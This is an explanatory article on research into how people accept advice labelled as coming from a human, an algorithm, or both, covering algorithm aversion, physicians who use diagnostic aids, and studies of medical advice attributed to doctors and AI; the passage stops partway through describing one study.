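# Presenting algorithmic advice as the joint work of a human and an algorithm

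## What it means to attribute advice to a human and an algorithm together

Hybrid attribution means telling people that advice comes from a human and an algorithm together. In this field, an algorithm is any fixed procedure that turns data into a forecast or a recommendation, from a simple average to a large AI model. Some people resist advice when they know an algorithm produced it, and naming a human alongside the algorithm is one proposed remedy.

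Suppose that the owner of a clothing shop has to decide how many winter coats to order, and receives the advice to order 140. That advice could arrive with any of four labels:

- A retail analyst recommends 140 coats.
- A forecasting algorithm recommends 140 coats.
- A retail analyst consulted a forecasting algorithm and recommends 140 coats.
- A forecasting algorithm recommends 140 coats, and a retail analyst has reviewed the figure.

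The advised number is the same under each label, so if the owner would order 140 coats under one label and 110 under another, the difference comes from the owner's beliefs about analysts, algorithms and how the two work together.

The same number can be accurately described as the work of people or of an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, averaged 415 people's guesses at the weight of a man in a photograph and got 163 pounds. They told some new participants that this figure was the average estimate of earlier participants, and told others that it was the output of an algorithm that had worked from such estimates. Both descriptions were accurate, since averaging is a simple algorithm. Businesses can also choose which contributor to emphasize. Logg and colleagues point out that Stitch Fix, which uses both algorithms and human stylists to pick clothes for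 its customers, puts a personal note from a stylist in each shipment, which directs the customer's attention to the human part.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight or a lower rating because it comes from an algorithm, when it is at least as good as the human alternative. Rejecting a worse algorithm is reasonable, so it doesn't count. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the paper's first study, participants used real application data to forecast how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 practice forecasts and saw the correct answer after each one. Others saw only their own forecasts tested, or both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. Across five studies of this kind,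 the model was more accurate than the humans, but people who had seen it forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

That result is too narrow to prove that people dislike algorithms in general, although other researchers often cite it that way. Logg and colleagues note that participants in the same studies who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than they chose the human.

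Their own experiments found algorithm appreciation, meaning that people gave the same advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds. They moved 45 percent of the way towards that figure when they believed an algorithm had produced it, and 30 percent when they believed other people had. The man weighed 164 pounds, so moving further was right. The pattern also held for forecasts of song rankings and predictions of whom a stranger would find attractive. The 119 researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected, on average, that people would give the algorithm's advice less weight. The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less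 than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, find a small average aversion to AI, with wide variation. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 comparisons between AI and a human doing the same task. Responses to AI were less favourable by 0.15 standard deviations on average. The middle half of the results ranged from −0.43 to 0.26, so many experiments found people favouring AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, but almost none in the most recent years.

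Qin and colleagues offered an explanation for the variation in a third meta-analysis, which covered more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, they found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. If either condition is not met, people prefer a human. For example, AI is good at diagnosing skin cancer, but patients prefer a human because they want personal treatment.

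Attributing advice to a human and an algorithm together might therefore help where people are averse to the algorithm. Where they already prefer the algorithm, as they perhaps do for the shop owner's coat forecast, there is no aversion to reduce, and adding a human to the label could even lower acceptance.

### Four ways to combine a human and an algorithm

An assisted expert is a human who decides after consulting an algorithm, like the analyst in the third coat label. The expert may follow, depart from or ignore the algorithm's output, and presents the advice as their own. Palmeira and Spassova (2015), in *Consumer reactions to professionals who use decision aids*, proposed that consumers object to decision aids only when professionals use them in place of their own judgment, not alongside it.

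With a reviewed algorithm, the order is reversed. The algorithm produces the advice, and a human then checks or approves it. "Reviewed" can mean very different amounts of effort. The analyst might rebuild the coat forecast from last year's sales, or might glance at the figure of 140, find it plausible and approve it. The shop owner sees only the label and cannot tell which happened.

Blended advice combines a human judgment and an algorithm's output by some rule, often an average. If the analyst's figure is 120 coats and the algorithm's is 160, the average is 140. The analyst affects the result, since a different judgment would have changed the average. But the analyst may never have seen the algorithm's figure, so blending alone doesn't mean anyone checked the algorithm's output.

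A human can also shape an algorithm while building it, by choosing its training data, its goals or the information it may use. Kornowicz and Thommes (2025), in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, studied this kind of influence through feature selection, in which a person or an algorithm chooses the pieces of information ("features") a model will use.

The 216 participants, all from the United Kingdom, worked on two sets of 20 yes-or-no problems. In one set they judged from a patient's details whether the patient had cardiovascular disease, and in the other, from match statistics, whether the home team had won a football match. For each problem they saw 12 features, with the six that the model used highlighted. They gave a first answer, and if the model's answer was different, they saw it and could change their own. They earned 20 pence for each correct answer.

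Participants were told that an algorithm, an expert or the two together had chosen the six features. One group of 109 participants picked the method they wanted, once for each set of problems, while the other 107 were assigned a method at random. The six features and the advice were the same regardless of the method.

People chose the combination of expert and algorithm most often, in 47.7 percent of 218 choices, compared with 32.1 percent for the expert alone and 20.2 percent for the algorithm alone. The order was less clear within each subject. The combination clearly beat both alternatives for football, but its lead over the expert for heart disease was too small to rule out chance.

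The preference disappeared once participants received the advice. They switched to the model's answer in 45 percent of the 2,669 cases where they disagreed with it, and Kornowicz and Thommes found no significant difference between the three selection methods. It also didn't matter whether participants had picked the method themselves. The subject mattered far more, with participants switching in 54 percent of disagreements about heart disease and 38 percent of those about football. They would have done better to switch more often, because the model was right in 62 percent of all disagreements and their final answers were right in only 47 percent.

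The null result could mean only that the experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect. The estimated odds of switching were slightly higher with the combined method than with the algorithm alone, and the uncertainty is wide enough to include odds about 80 percent higher. There is also reason to expect little effect from this kind of human involvement, because an expert who chose blood pressure and cholesterol as inputs has never seen the patient and cannot notice when the model is wrong about that patient.

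### Adjusting the advice oneself

A different way to reduce aversion to algorithms is to give the person receiving the advice some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. For instance, the shop owner might be allowed to raise or lower the recommended 140 coats by five.

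Evidence that people like to adjust an algorithm's forecasts is not evidence that they value a stranger's review of them. Both remedies involve a human as well as the algorithm, but an owner who adjusts the figure knows exactly what the human contributed, and may like the advice better because it is now partly the owner's own. An owner who reads that an analyst reviewed the figure has gained no control and has to take the analyst's contribution on trust.

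The same caution applies to the meta-analysis by Li and colleagues, who found that "human involvement" made no difference to acceptance. They defined it as how much the user took part in or oversaw the AI's work, which is different from naming an expert in a label. Their more relevant finding is that people accepted AI more readily when it gave advice than when it carried out decisions with little human intervention. This is at least consistent with people wanting a human to make the final decision, though that human was often the user.

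### What acceptance has to rise above

A claim that hybrid attribution "raised acceptance" is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers compared it with. A comparison with an algorithm-only label shows whether mentioning the human raises acceptance, while a comparison with a human-only label shows whether mentioning the algorithm still lowers it.

The two comparisons can give opposite answers. In the photograph experiment, people moved 45 percent of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30 percent of the way towards that of other people. Suppose a third group had read that the advice came from people and an algorithm together, and had moved 38 percent of the way. The hybrid label would have raised acceptance compared with the human-only label but lowered it compared with the algorithm-only label. A company that already discloses its algorithm would need the second comparison.

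When people are averse to algorithms, the usual hope is that they will accept advice from a human and an algorithm together more readily than advice from an algorithm alone, and perhaps as readily as advice from a human. An experiment without a human-only group cannot show how much of the aversion remains. The feature-selection experiment had no such group because a machine learning model gave all the advice.

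The advice must also be the same under each label. If an analyst's review improves the coat forecast and the owner then follows it more closely, the cause could be the label or the better forecast. Status can also confound the comparison, because a label such as "a leading specialist and an algorithm" adds expertise as well as a human. People might respond just as favorably to "an algorithm that leading specialists designed".

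Comparing acceptance before and after a label change is weaker still, because both Li and colleagues and Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to AI have grown less negative over the years. If a company added a human reviewer to its label two years ago and acceptance has risen since, it might have risen just as much without a reviewer.

### Four measures of acceptance

Researchers measure acceptance in several ways, and the results do not always agree. The simplest measure is stated preference, in which participants say which source of advice they would rather have. This puts the options side by side, which rarely happens outside a survey, and participants give up nothing by asking for both. A second measure is a rating, such as how much participants trust the advice on a scale from 1 to 7. A third is their intention to follow it. Researchers often measure intentions with a vignette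 experiment, in which people read a description of a situation, with one detail varied at random, and say how they would react. This method suits medical and legal decisions that would be unethical to stage, but participants are only imagining the illness or lawsuit.

The fourth measure is what people do with the advice. In a judge-advisor experiment a person makes an estimate, receives advice and may then revise the estimate. When the answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

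weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the shop owner first plans to order 100 coats, receives the advice to order 140 and settles on 120, the weight of advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 20 / 40 = 0.5. Staying at 100 would give a weight of 0, and moving to 140 would give 1. Moving away from the advice, or past it, would give a value outside that range, and Logg and colleagues followed a common practice by resetting such values to 0 or 1. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

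The best weight depends on the quality of the advice. When the advice comes from one person who is no better informed than oneself, averaging the two estimates (a weight of 0.5) usually works well, but people typically move only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward the advice. Advice that is much better than one's own guess warrants more weight, and bad advice warrants none. An average weight can also hide differences between individuals. If half of a group ignores the advice and half adopts it outright, the mean is the same as if everyone had moved halfway.

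The measure does not work for yes-or-no answers, which have no halfway point. That is why Kornowicz and Thommes counted switches instead.

Their participants preferred a combination but did not act on that preference, and another study found a similar pattern. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found that people forecasting world events said they preferred hybrid advice, but the source of advice did not affect how persuasive they found it. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suspected that the choice of measure might explain a contradiction in earlier research. In studies that asked for a preference, people favoured algorithmic forecasts until they saw how the forecasts had turned out, and human ones afterwards. Studies of advice-taking had reported the reverse, though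 they also used a different kind of forecasting task.

Li and colleagues at first found similar averages for attitudes and behaviour, but once they allowed for other differences between the studies, behaviour was clearly less favourable to AI. Attitudes therefore don't always exaggerate aversion, and a result on one measure can't be assumed to hold for the other.

### Whether the human changes anything

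The questions of whether the label changes how readily people accept the advice, and whether the human changes the advice itself, recur in the cases where organisations and researchers have tried hybrid attribution.

Label experiments can measure only the effect of the label. The experimenter gives every group identical advice, so the human mentioned in the label has, by design, made no difference to it. If acceptance rises, the cause is people's belief about what the human did. Outside the laboratory, that belief may be true, or the human's involvement may be nominal, meaning that it exists on paper or in a label but has little or no effect on the output.

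Finding out whether a human reviewer actually examines the algorithm's advice requires evidence of what the reviewer sees, how long the review takes and how often the reviewer changes the result. The rate of changes is hard to interpret alone, because a careful reviewer of a very good algorithm would change almost nothing, and so would a reviewer who never looked. The two differ when the algorithm is wrong. If the forecast of 140 coats rests on a typing error in last year's sales, an analyst who examines it might catch the mistake, while one who merely approves it will send it to the shop owner under a human's name.

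## Professionals and physicians who consult an algorithm

A physician who consults a diagnostic program is an assisted expert, since the physician still decides. Patients in the early experiments minded this arrangement, which suggests that they object to more than machines making decisions. The idea of presenting human and algorithm as partners developed partly in response to that finding.

### Physicians who lost standing by using a computer

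*Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments. In the first, students imagined having a possible ankle fracture and read about their visit to a physician, who used either no computer aid, an unspecified aid, or an aid developed at a prestigious medical centre. They then rated the visit on five criteria, the most important being the physician's diagnostic ability. The second experiment replaced the fracture with a possible deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The third randomly assigned 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room to the same three kinds of physician.

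The fourth experiment, with 131 third- and fourth-year medical students, varied what the physician did with the computer's recommendation. Some students read about a physician who followed it. Others read about one who overrode it by treating the patient either less or more aggressively than the computer advised. A further group read about a physician with no aid.

In all four experiments, participants rated the unaided physician highest for diagnostic ability. The prestigious medical centre did not eliminate this difference. The medical students' ratings are the most surprising, because a physician who overrides a computer has not handed the decision over to it. Therefore, neither fear that the machine was in charge nor unfamiliarity with medicine can be the whole explanation, at least for medical students.

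These experiments had no computer-only group, so they leave open whether patients would have preferred the assisted physician to a computer working alone.

In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) tested whether patients think less of physicians for seeking any advice or only for seeking it from a computer. Participants rated a physician who used a computer below one who worked unaided, but they did not rate a physician who asked an expert colleague below the unaided one.

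In two further experiments, the same researchers looked for differences between people. Attitudes towards statistics were unrelated to how people felt about the computer aid. People with a more internal "locus of control", who see their health as depending on their own actions, felt better about unaided care and worse about computer-aided care. This correlation doesn't explain why a computer should threaten someone's sense of control when a second doctor does not.

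Pezzo, Nash and colleagues, in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, asked whether a physician loses standing by ignoring an available aid. Participants read about a diagnosis by a physician or, for comparison, by an auto mechanic. Half were told that a computer aid had been available but not consulted. For the physician, this did not significantly change ratings of competence, whether the case turned out well or badly. If real patients react the same way, a physician who cares about reputation has a reason not to use the aid, since using it loses the physician some respect and ignoring it does not.

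The penalty has persisted since the diagnostic programs of the 2000s. In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults fictional advertisements for family doctors. The control advertisement did not mention AI, and the others were similar but mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a scale from 1 to 5, average competence ratings fell from 3.85 without AI to 3.66 with diagnostic AI, and willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16. Ratings of trustworthiness and empathy also fell.

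Even administrative AI lowered the doctor's perceived competence, to 3.71, although appointment-booking software has no bearing on whether a doctor can recognise pneumonia. The respondents may have been reacting to the mention of AI as much as to any view about its medical judgment. An advertisement is also an unusual way to learn that a doctor uses AI. A doctor who advertises AI seems proud of it, so a reader could reasonably infer that the doctor relies on it heavily. The differences were small, between 0.16 and 0.41 standard deviations, and the advertisements did not explain what the doctor did with the AI's output.

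### Aids that add to expert judgment

That missing explanation may matter because "The physician used a diagnostic aid" could describe a physician who thought hard and then consulted a computer, or one who typed in the symptoms and read out the answer. Palmeira and Spassova separated these possibilities in three online experiments. Participants judged professionals who based their recommendations on expertise alone, decision aids alone, or both.

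People reacted badly to professionals who relied on decision aids alone, but not to those who combined an aid with their own judgment. In some comparisons, they rated the combination more highly than expertise alone.

This fits the students and patients in the first three experiments by Arkes and colleagues, who may have assumed that the computer did the thinking. It fits the medical students less well, since they gave lower ratings even to a physician who had overruled the computer. Medicine may be a harder case than other services, or medical students may hold doctors to a standard that consumers don't apply. Palmeira and Spassova caution that they examined only three contexts and one way of using an aid.

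Participants preferred the combination to the expert alone when they could compare the two. Some of the experiments showed each person more than one kind of professional, while others showed each person only one. Suppose a patient with a sore ankle reads about a single doctor, who examines the ankle and then consults a computer. The patient has to judge this doctor against a vague idea of what doctors normally do. That idea probably doesn't include a computer, so the patient has to explain why the doctor used one, and one possible explanation is that the doctor was unsure.

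Now suppose that the patient reads about two doctors. Both examine the ankle and use their own judgment, but one also checks the conclusion against a computer. Using the computer no longer looks like a sign of weakness, because the patient can see that the examination is the same with or without it.

The situation determines which result is the better guide. Patients in a consulting room meet one doctor and usually have nothing to compare the visit with. Someone choosing between two clinics' websites is more like a participant in the side-by-side experiment. Side-by-side comparisons also make it obvious what the researchers are interested in, and participants may feel they ought to approve of the more thorough option.

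People seem less concerned about doctors using AI when they have time to discuss it. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and many took it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. They knew that AI was the topic and had time to think about what it would add, whereas people in the experiment by Reis and colleagues saw a single advertisement. The focus group participants also had their own doctors in mind, and several said that their trust came from a long relationship. Someone reading an advertisement does not know the doctor, so the use of AI may be one of the few things they know about them.

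### Uniqueness neglect and the supporting role of AI

In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) studied a more radical change, in which AI provided the care itself. They compared human and automated providers across prevention, diagnosis and treatment. People were less likely to use a service when AI provided it, and they would pay more to switch from an AI provider to a comparable human than to switch the other way.

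The paper's explanation is uniqueness neglect, the worry that an algorithm will overlook what is particular to one's own case. This worry can persist despite good evidence that the algorithm works. A patient may accept that an AI diagnoses 85 percent of people correctly and still expect to be among the other 15 percent, because she thinks her symptoms are unusual or her medical history is complicated. She assumes that a doctor would notice these things.

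Several of the studies tested this explanation. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted medical AI more strongly. In another study, participants' worry that AI would neglect their uniqueness statistically accounted for their resistance. This evidence is suggestive, but people who dislike medical AI for some other reason might also report that worry when asked. The experiments that changed the situation are more persuasive. Resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, and when participants were choosing for somebody else. The second result is hard to explain as a general distrust of machines, which ought to apply to other people's health as well.

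In Study 9, the resistance disappeared again when AI only supported a human healthcare provider's decision instead of replacing the provider. A simple explanation, based on uniqueness neglect, is that the human can pay attention to whatever the algorithm misses.

Study 9 is consistent with uniqueness neglect but doesn't isolate it, because a doctor who makes the decision can also answer questions, offer comfort and take the blame if things go wrong. Adding a doctor changes all of this at once.

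Study 9 also seems to contradict Arkes and colleagues, who found that people rated a physician who used a computer lower than one who didn't. The conflict may come partly from what was measured. Arkes and colleagues asked mainly how able the physician was, whereas Longoni and colleagues were interested in whether people would use the care, and a patient can think slightly less of a doctor's skill and still accept the treatment. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Reis and colleagues found that people were also less willing to make an appointment. Participants may also have had different alternatives in mind. In a set of studies about AI that replaces doctors, it is reassuring that a doctor keeps the decision, whereas people who saw an advertisement for a family doctor weren't expecting the doctor to be replaced.

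Later accounts of study 9 changed the human's role. In the original abstract, the human is an expert who makes a decision with the AI's support. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) describes the same study as one in which people were happy to use AI if a human oversaw its decisions. NYU Stern's summary, *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*, recommends enlisting physicians to "verify and endorse" the AI's recommendations. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients don't trust AI*, which reports on a *Harvard Business Review* article about the research, a physician likewise confirms an algorithm's decision.

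In those later descriptions, the physician reviews the algorithm's recommendation. The difference is practical as well as verbal, because endorsing a recommendation can take a physician much less time than reaching a decision. A hospital that wanted to save money would therefore have good reason to prefer endorsement. Patients' acceptance of a doctor who decides with AI support does not yet show that they would accept a doctor who signs off on the AI's decision.

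### When the AI is better than the doctor

If a hospital's AI is more accurate than its doctors, the hospital might not need to mention a doctor at all, and publishing the accuracy figures might be enough. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, argued that the 2019 paper contained evidence for this but failed to draw attention to it.

Their evidence came from studies 3A, 3B and 3C, which shared a design and covered screening for skin cancer, triage of a possible emergency, and surgery to implant a pacemaker. Participants compared provider X, who was always human, with provider Y, who was another human for some participants and a computer for others. They rated their preference from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured Y. The researchers also varied the providers' track records, so that Y's was equal to X's, slightly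 better or much better.

When the two records were equal, participants tended to prefer the human to the computer. When the computer's record was better, they preferred the computer. Pezzo and Beckstead took the average ratings from the paper and calculated a lower 95 percent confidence limit for each, assuming that the groups were of equal size:

| Service | Computer slightly better: average (lower limit) | Computer much better: average (lower limit) |
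|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 (4.07) | 5.97 (5.60) |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 (4.21) | 5.54 (5.07) |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 (4.81) | 5.48 (5.11) |

Every lower limit is above 4, though the one for a slight advantage in skin cancer screening is only just above it. Accuracy also had two to three times as large an effect on the ratings, by a standard measure of effect size, as whether Y was a human or a computer.

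Longoni and colleagues had concluded the opposite from these data, writing that people resisted medical AI even when it was explicitly superior. The two sides were making different comparisons. For example, people might rate a more accurate human at 5.5 and an equally accurate computer at 4.75. They would then prefer the computer to the less accurate human, since 4.75 is above 4, as Pezzo and Beckstead argued. They would also give the computer less credit for its accuracy than a human, as Longoni and colleagues argued. Both can be true, but a hospital can use only the first comparison to predict which provider patients would choose.

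Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that people always reject AI. They argued that resistance is one consideration in a "compensatory" decision, in which a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. A patient who dislikes automated care might still choose it if it is accurate or cheap enough. Under a non-compensatory rule, the patient would refuse it regardless.

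In study 4 by Longoni and colleagues, participants repeatedly chose among three providers who differed in type (human or automated), accuracy and price. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature added to or subtracted from a provider's appeal. The average estimates were −29.78 for an automated provider, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for price. They concluded that provider type mattered most, followed closely by accuracy, with price far behind.

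That ranking depends on the options offered. Accuracy varied only between 81 and 87 percent, and price between $20 and $60. A wider range of accuracy would probably have made it look more important. Participants also differed a great deal in how they felt about automation. The standard deviation for provider type was 52.23, considerably larger than the average. If individual values followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the automated provider, other things being equal.

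Pezzo and Beckstead welcomed the clarification but still objected to how algorithm aversion was presented. In *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory* (2020), they reported that, to their knowledge, none of the more than 25 articles citing the 2019 paper mentioned that resistance occurred only when human and AI were equally accurate. At least two wrongly cited it as evidence of aversion to a more accurate AI. Pezzo and Beckstead also argued that study 4 could not show whether accuracy made up for the dislike of AI, because each participant saw only 7 of the 18 possible combinations of features.

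By the end of the exchange, there was little disagreement that patients prefer a human to an equally good AI and that a sufficiently better AI can overcome that preference. A hybrid can therefore win acceptance through either a doctor's involvement or a good track record. A later experiment varied both. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI system had diagnosed a rash, then showed them two versions of the visit and asked which inspired greater trust. Medical Xpress' *The algorithm will see you now* (2026) reported that better AI performance, the presence of a clinician and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration each raised trust.

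Publishing a good track record may work less well outside an experiment. Longoni and colleagues note that they presented the providers in studies 3A to 3C side by side to make their accuracy easy to compare. A patient who hears only that an AI is right 87 percent of the time may not know whether that is good. Pezzo and Beckstead also acknowledge that uniqueness neglect gives people a reason to doubt that the figure applies to them. A doctor's involvement could reassure patients who aren't persuaded by a statistic.

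### A false belief or a different process

In study 9, participants learned that an AI would decide about their care in one case and that a human would in the other. The two arrangements could produce different decisions, so preferring the human's need not be a mistake. The result therefore may not mean that mentioning a doctor corrected a false belief that algorithms treat everyone alike. Experiments that keep the advice fixed and change only its label, as later ones on medical advice from "human + AI" do, are better suited to finding a bias.

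Whether patients are right to worry about uniqueness neglect depends on the algorithm. A program that uses a hundred measurements may distinguish between patients more finely than a doctor could. But a doctor can learn by asking that a patient broke the same ankle ten years ago, which a program with no input for old injuries can't take into account. Patients usually don't know which kind of program their clinic has.

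If a patient wrongly believes that an algorithm ignores individual differences, mentioning a doctor doesn't correct that belief. The patient can keep believing it and feel reassured because the doctor will consider those differences. Describing the AI's care as personalised, as Longoni and colleagues did in another of their studies, addresses the belief more directly.

Adding a doctor's name to an algorithm's advice might appeal to patients partly because they overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. *For patients to trust medical AI they need to understand it*, published in Harvard Business Review, reported that consumers regard AI's medical decisions as a black box and wrongly believe that they understand human decisions better.

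One way to separate the explanations is to keep the doctor in charge and vary what the doctor does. If patients only need to hear that a human is involved, the details of the doctor's work should hardly matter. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two such vignette experiments, run in Germany. Participants imagined four visits to an unfamiliar eye doctor, including a screening for diabetic eye disease and an emergency. The doctor made the final diagnosis in every version.

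The first experiment had 489 participants. For some, the doctor worked without AI. For others, the AI highlighted features in images of the retina and left the interpretation to the doctor. For the rest, the AI also suggested a preliminary diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the decision averaged 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. The suggested diagnosis also raised uniqueness neglect from 2.93 to 3.24.

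The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. Some doctors looked at it together with the medical information, while others made their own assessment first. Participants trusted a doctor who received a suggested diagnosis less than one who received highlighted images, but only when the doctor looked at everything together. When the doctor made an assessment first, the difference in trust was not significant. Uniqueness neglect followed the same pattern.

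In their written comments, participants worried, apparently on their own, that a wrong suggestion from the AI would sway the doctor. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency of a human reviewer to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Participants saw an independent first assessment as some protection against it.

These results favour the explanation that patients care about the process. They also suggest a broader understanding of uniqueness neglect, because patients' worry varied with how the doctor worked, even though a doctor was always present. The worry seems to be about whether anyone involved will consider the patient's own case.

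The effects were modest, and weaker still on willingness to follow the advice, the measure closest to behaviour. Willingness averaged 5.62 with highlighted images and 5.42 with a suggested diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the order of events had no clear effect on willingness either. Participants had doubts about how some doctors reached their decisions, but on average they still intended to do what the doctor recommended.

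The vignettes also showed participants part of the doctor's work that patients rarely see, since a label such as "assisted by AI" doesn't show whether the doctor studied the scan before opening the program.

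## Medical advice labelled as coming from a doctor and AI

Patients who get a written answer from a health website know only what the site states about the author. Researchers can therefore give everyone the same answer and change only the stated author. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, did this with 2,280 people in two preregistered studies, whose design and analysis they put on record before collecting the data.

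### Identical answers under three labels

Each participant read four short exchanges from a medical platform, in which a patient asked about a topic such as acid reflux or giving up smoking and received a reply. A third of the participants saw the replies labelled as the work of a human doctor, a third as the work of AI, and a third as the joint work of a doctor and AI.

The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, who rated the replies from 1 to 7. People who saw the human label rated the replies 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than people who saw the AI label did, and 0.29 more reliable than people who saw the hybrid label did. For empathy, the differences were 0.27 and 0.26. These effects are small. A person chosen at random from the human group would give a higher reliability rating than one chosen at random from the AI group about 58 percent of the time.

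Participants rated replies with the hybrid label no higher than replies with the AI label on either rating. With 350 people per label, the study had a 95 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, so it would almost certainly have shown a difference if adding a doctor had raised the ratings to the level of the doctor label. The labels didn't affect how easy participants found the replies to understand, so participants weren't simply giving AI lower ratings on everything.

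The second study repeated the experiment with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. The pattern for reliability and empathy was the same. The researchers also asked how willing participants would be to follow the advice. Willingness was at least 0.31 standard deviations lower under both the AI and hybrid labels than under the human label.

The only measure of what people did came at the end, when participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. Of those with the human label, 19.3 percent did so, compared with 18.5 percent for the AI label and 22.9 percent for the hybrid. Neither the AI nor the hybrid label differed reliably from the human one. With 410 people per label, the data are compatible with the odds of saving the hybrid's link being slightly lower than for the doctor's or up to about 75 percent higher. Saving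 a link also shows only interest in a service, and someone curious to try a medical chatbot might still not change a prescription on its advice.

People still favour a human source, though they have since had more time to get used to chatbots. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a July 2025 experiment in which 1,502 US adults saw health advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse's advice more credible than that of either AI. The experiment had no hybrid label, but it suggests that a professional's name won't reassure everyone, because participants who were more sceptical of medicine thought the AI nurse more competent and the human nurse less competent.

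### A chatbot's answer, revised by a doctor

In the second study by Reis and colleagues, the hybrid source was "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor", which is a reviewed algorithm. The description of the platform gave the doctor an even smaller role, reviewing every reply but making changes only if necessary. A patient could reasonably imagine a doctor skimming hundreds of replies a day. The result therefore doesn't show how people would respond to an assisted expert, such as a doctor who reads the question, consults a chatbot and writes the reply.

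The hybrid label was also the only accurate one. The researchers had given the patients' questions to ChatGPT 3.5, and a physician had edited its replies, added information and checked them for medical accuracy.

A doctor had therefore done the work that the hybrid label described, but participants did not judge the replies more favorably for it. The human label was false, so a clinic that uses AI to draft its advice cannot honestly gain the advantage that label gave. The same problem arises when doctors send patients messages drafted by AI.

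Reis and colleagues suggest uniqueness neglect as one possible explanation for the lower ratings. This is hard to reconcile with Longoni and colleagues' finding that resistance to medical AI disappeared when people chose for somebody else. The patients in these exchanges were strangers to the participants, who couldn't ask their own questions, yet the ratings were still lower. Participants may have imagined themselves as the patient, or the lower ratings may have had another cause, such as the feeling that a machine doesn't care.

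Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, found much the same result in China. They had 249 undergraduates read an online consultation about AIDS or heart disease with an autonomous AI, a "human-involved AI" or a human physician. The diagnosis and treatment options for each disease were the same whatever the source. On a scale from 1 to 7, average source credibility was 4.55 for the AI, 4.56 for the human-involved AI and 4.85 for the physician. A measure of persuasion, which included willingness to accept the diagnosis and follow the treatment advice, averaged 4.34, 4.39 and 4.78. The physician scored reliably higher than both AI sources, which did not differ reliably from each other.

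The human's involvement may have added so little because the students still thought of the human-involved AI as close to an AI working alone, even though they had read that humans were involved. Guo and Chen asked them to rate how far the source was an autonomous AI, on a scale where lower numbers meant more autonomous. The autonomous AI averaged 2.71, the human-involved AI 3.20 and the physician 5.52. The name "human-involved AI" probably didn't help, since it grammatically describes a kind of AI.

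Explaining the diagnosis made a bigger difference. Each student read a short consultation without an explanation, then a longer one in which the source went through the symptoms, the possible diagnoses and the reasons for choosing one. Average credibility rose from 4.20 to 5.12, about three times the gap between the AI and the physician. Some of the rise could come from the extra length or from everyone reading the short version first. Even so, a clinic that wants patients to believe an AI's advice may gain more by explaining the advice than by adding a doctor to the label.

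If patients object only to doctors who review an AI's answer, they should respond better to a doctor whom AI assists. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of label in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. In their third experiment, 100 people each rated ten answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on the website HealthTap and the rest from GPT-3, an early language model. Physicians had sorted the GPT-3 answers into more and less accurate ones. Each participant was randomly told that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a "Doctor assisted by A.I."

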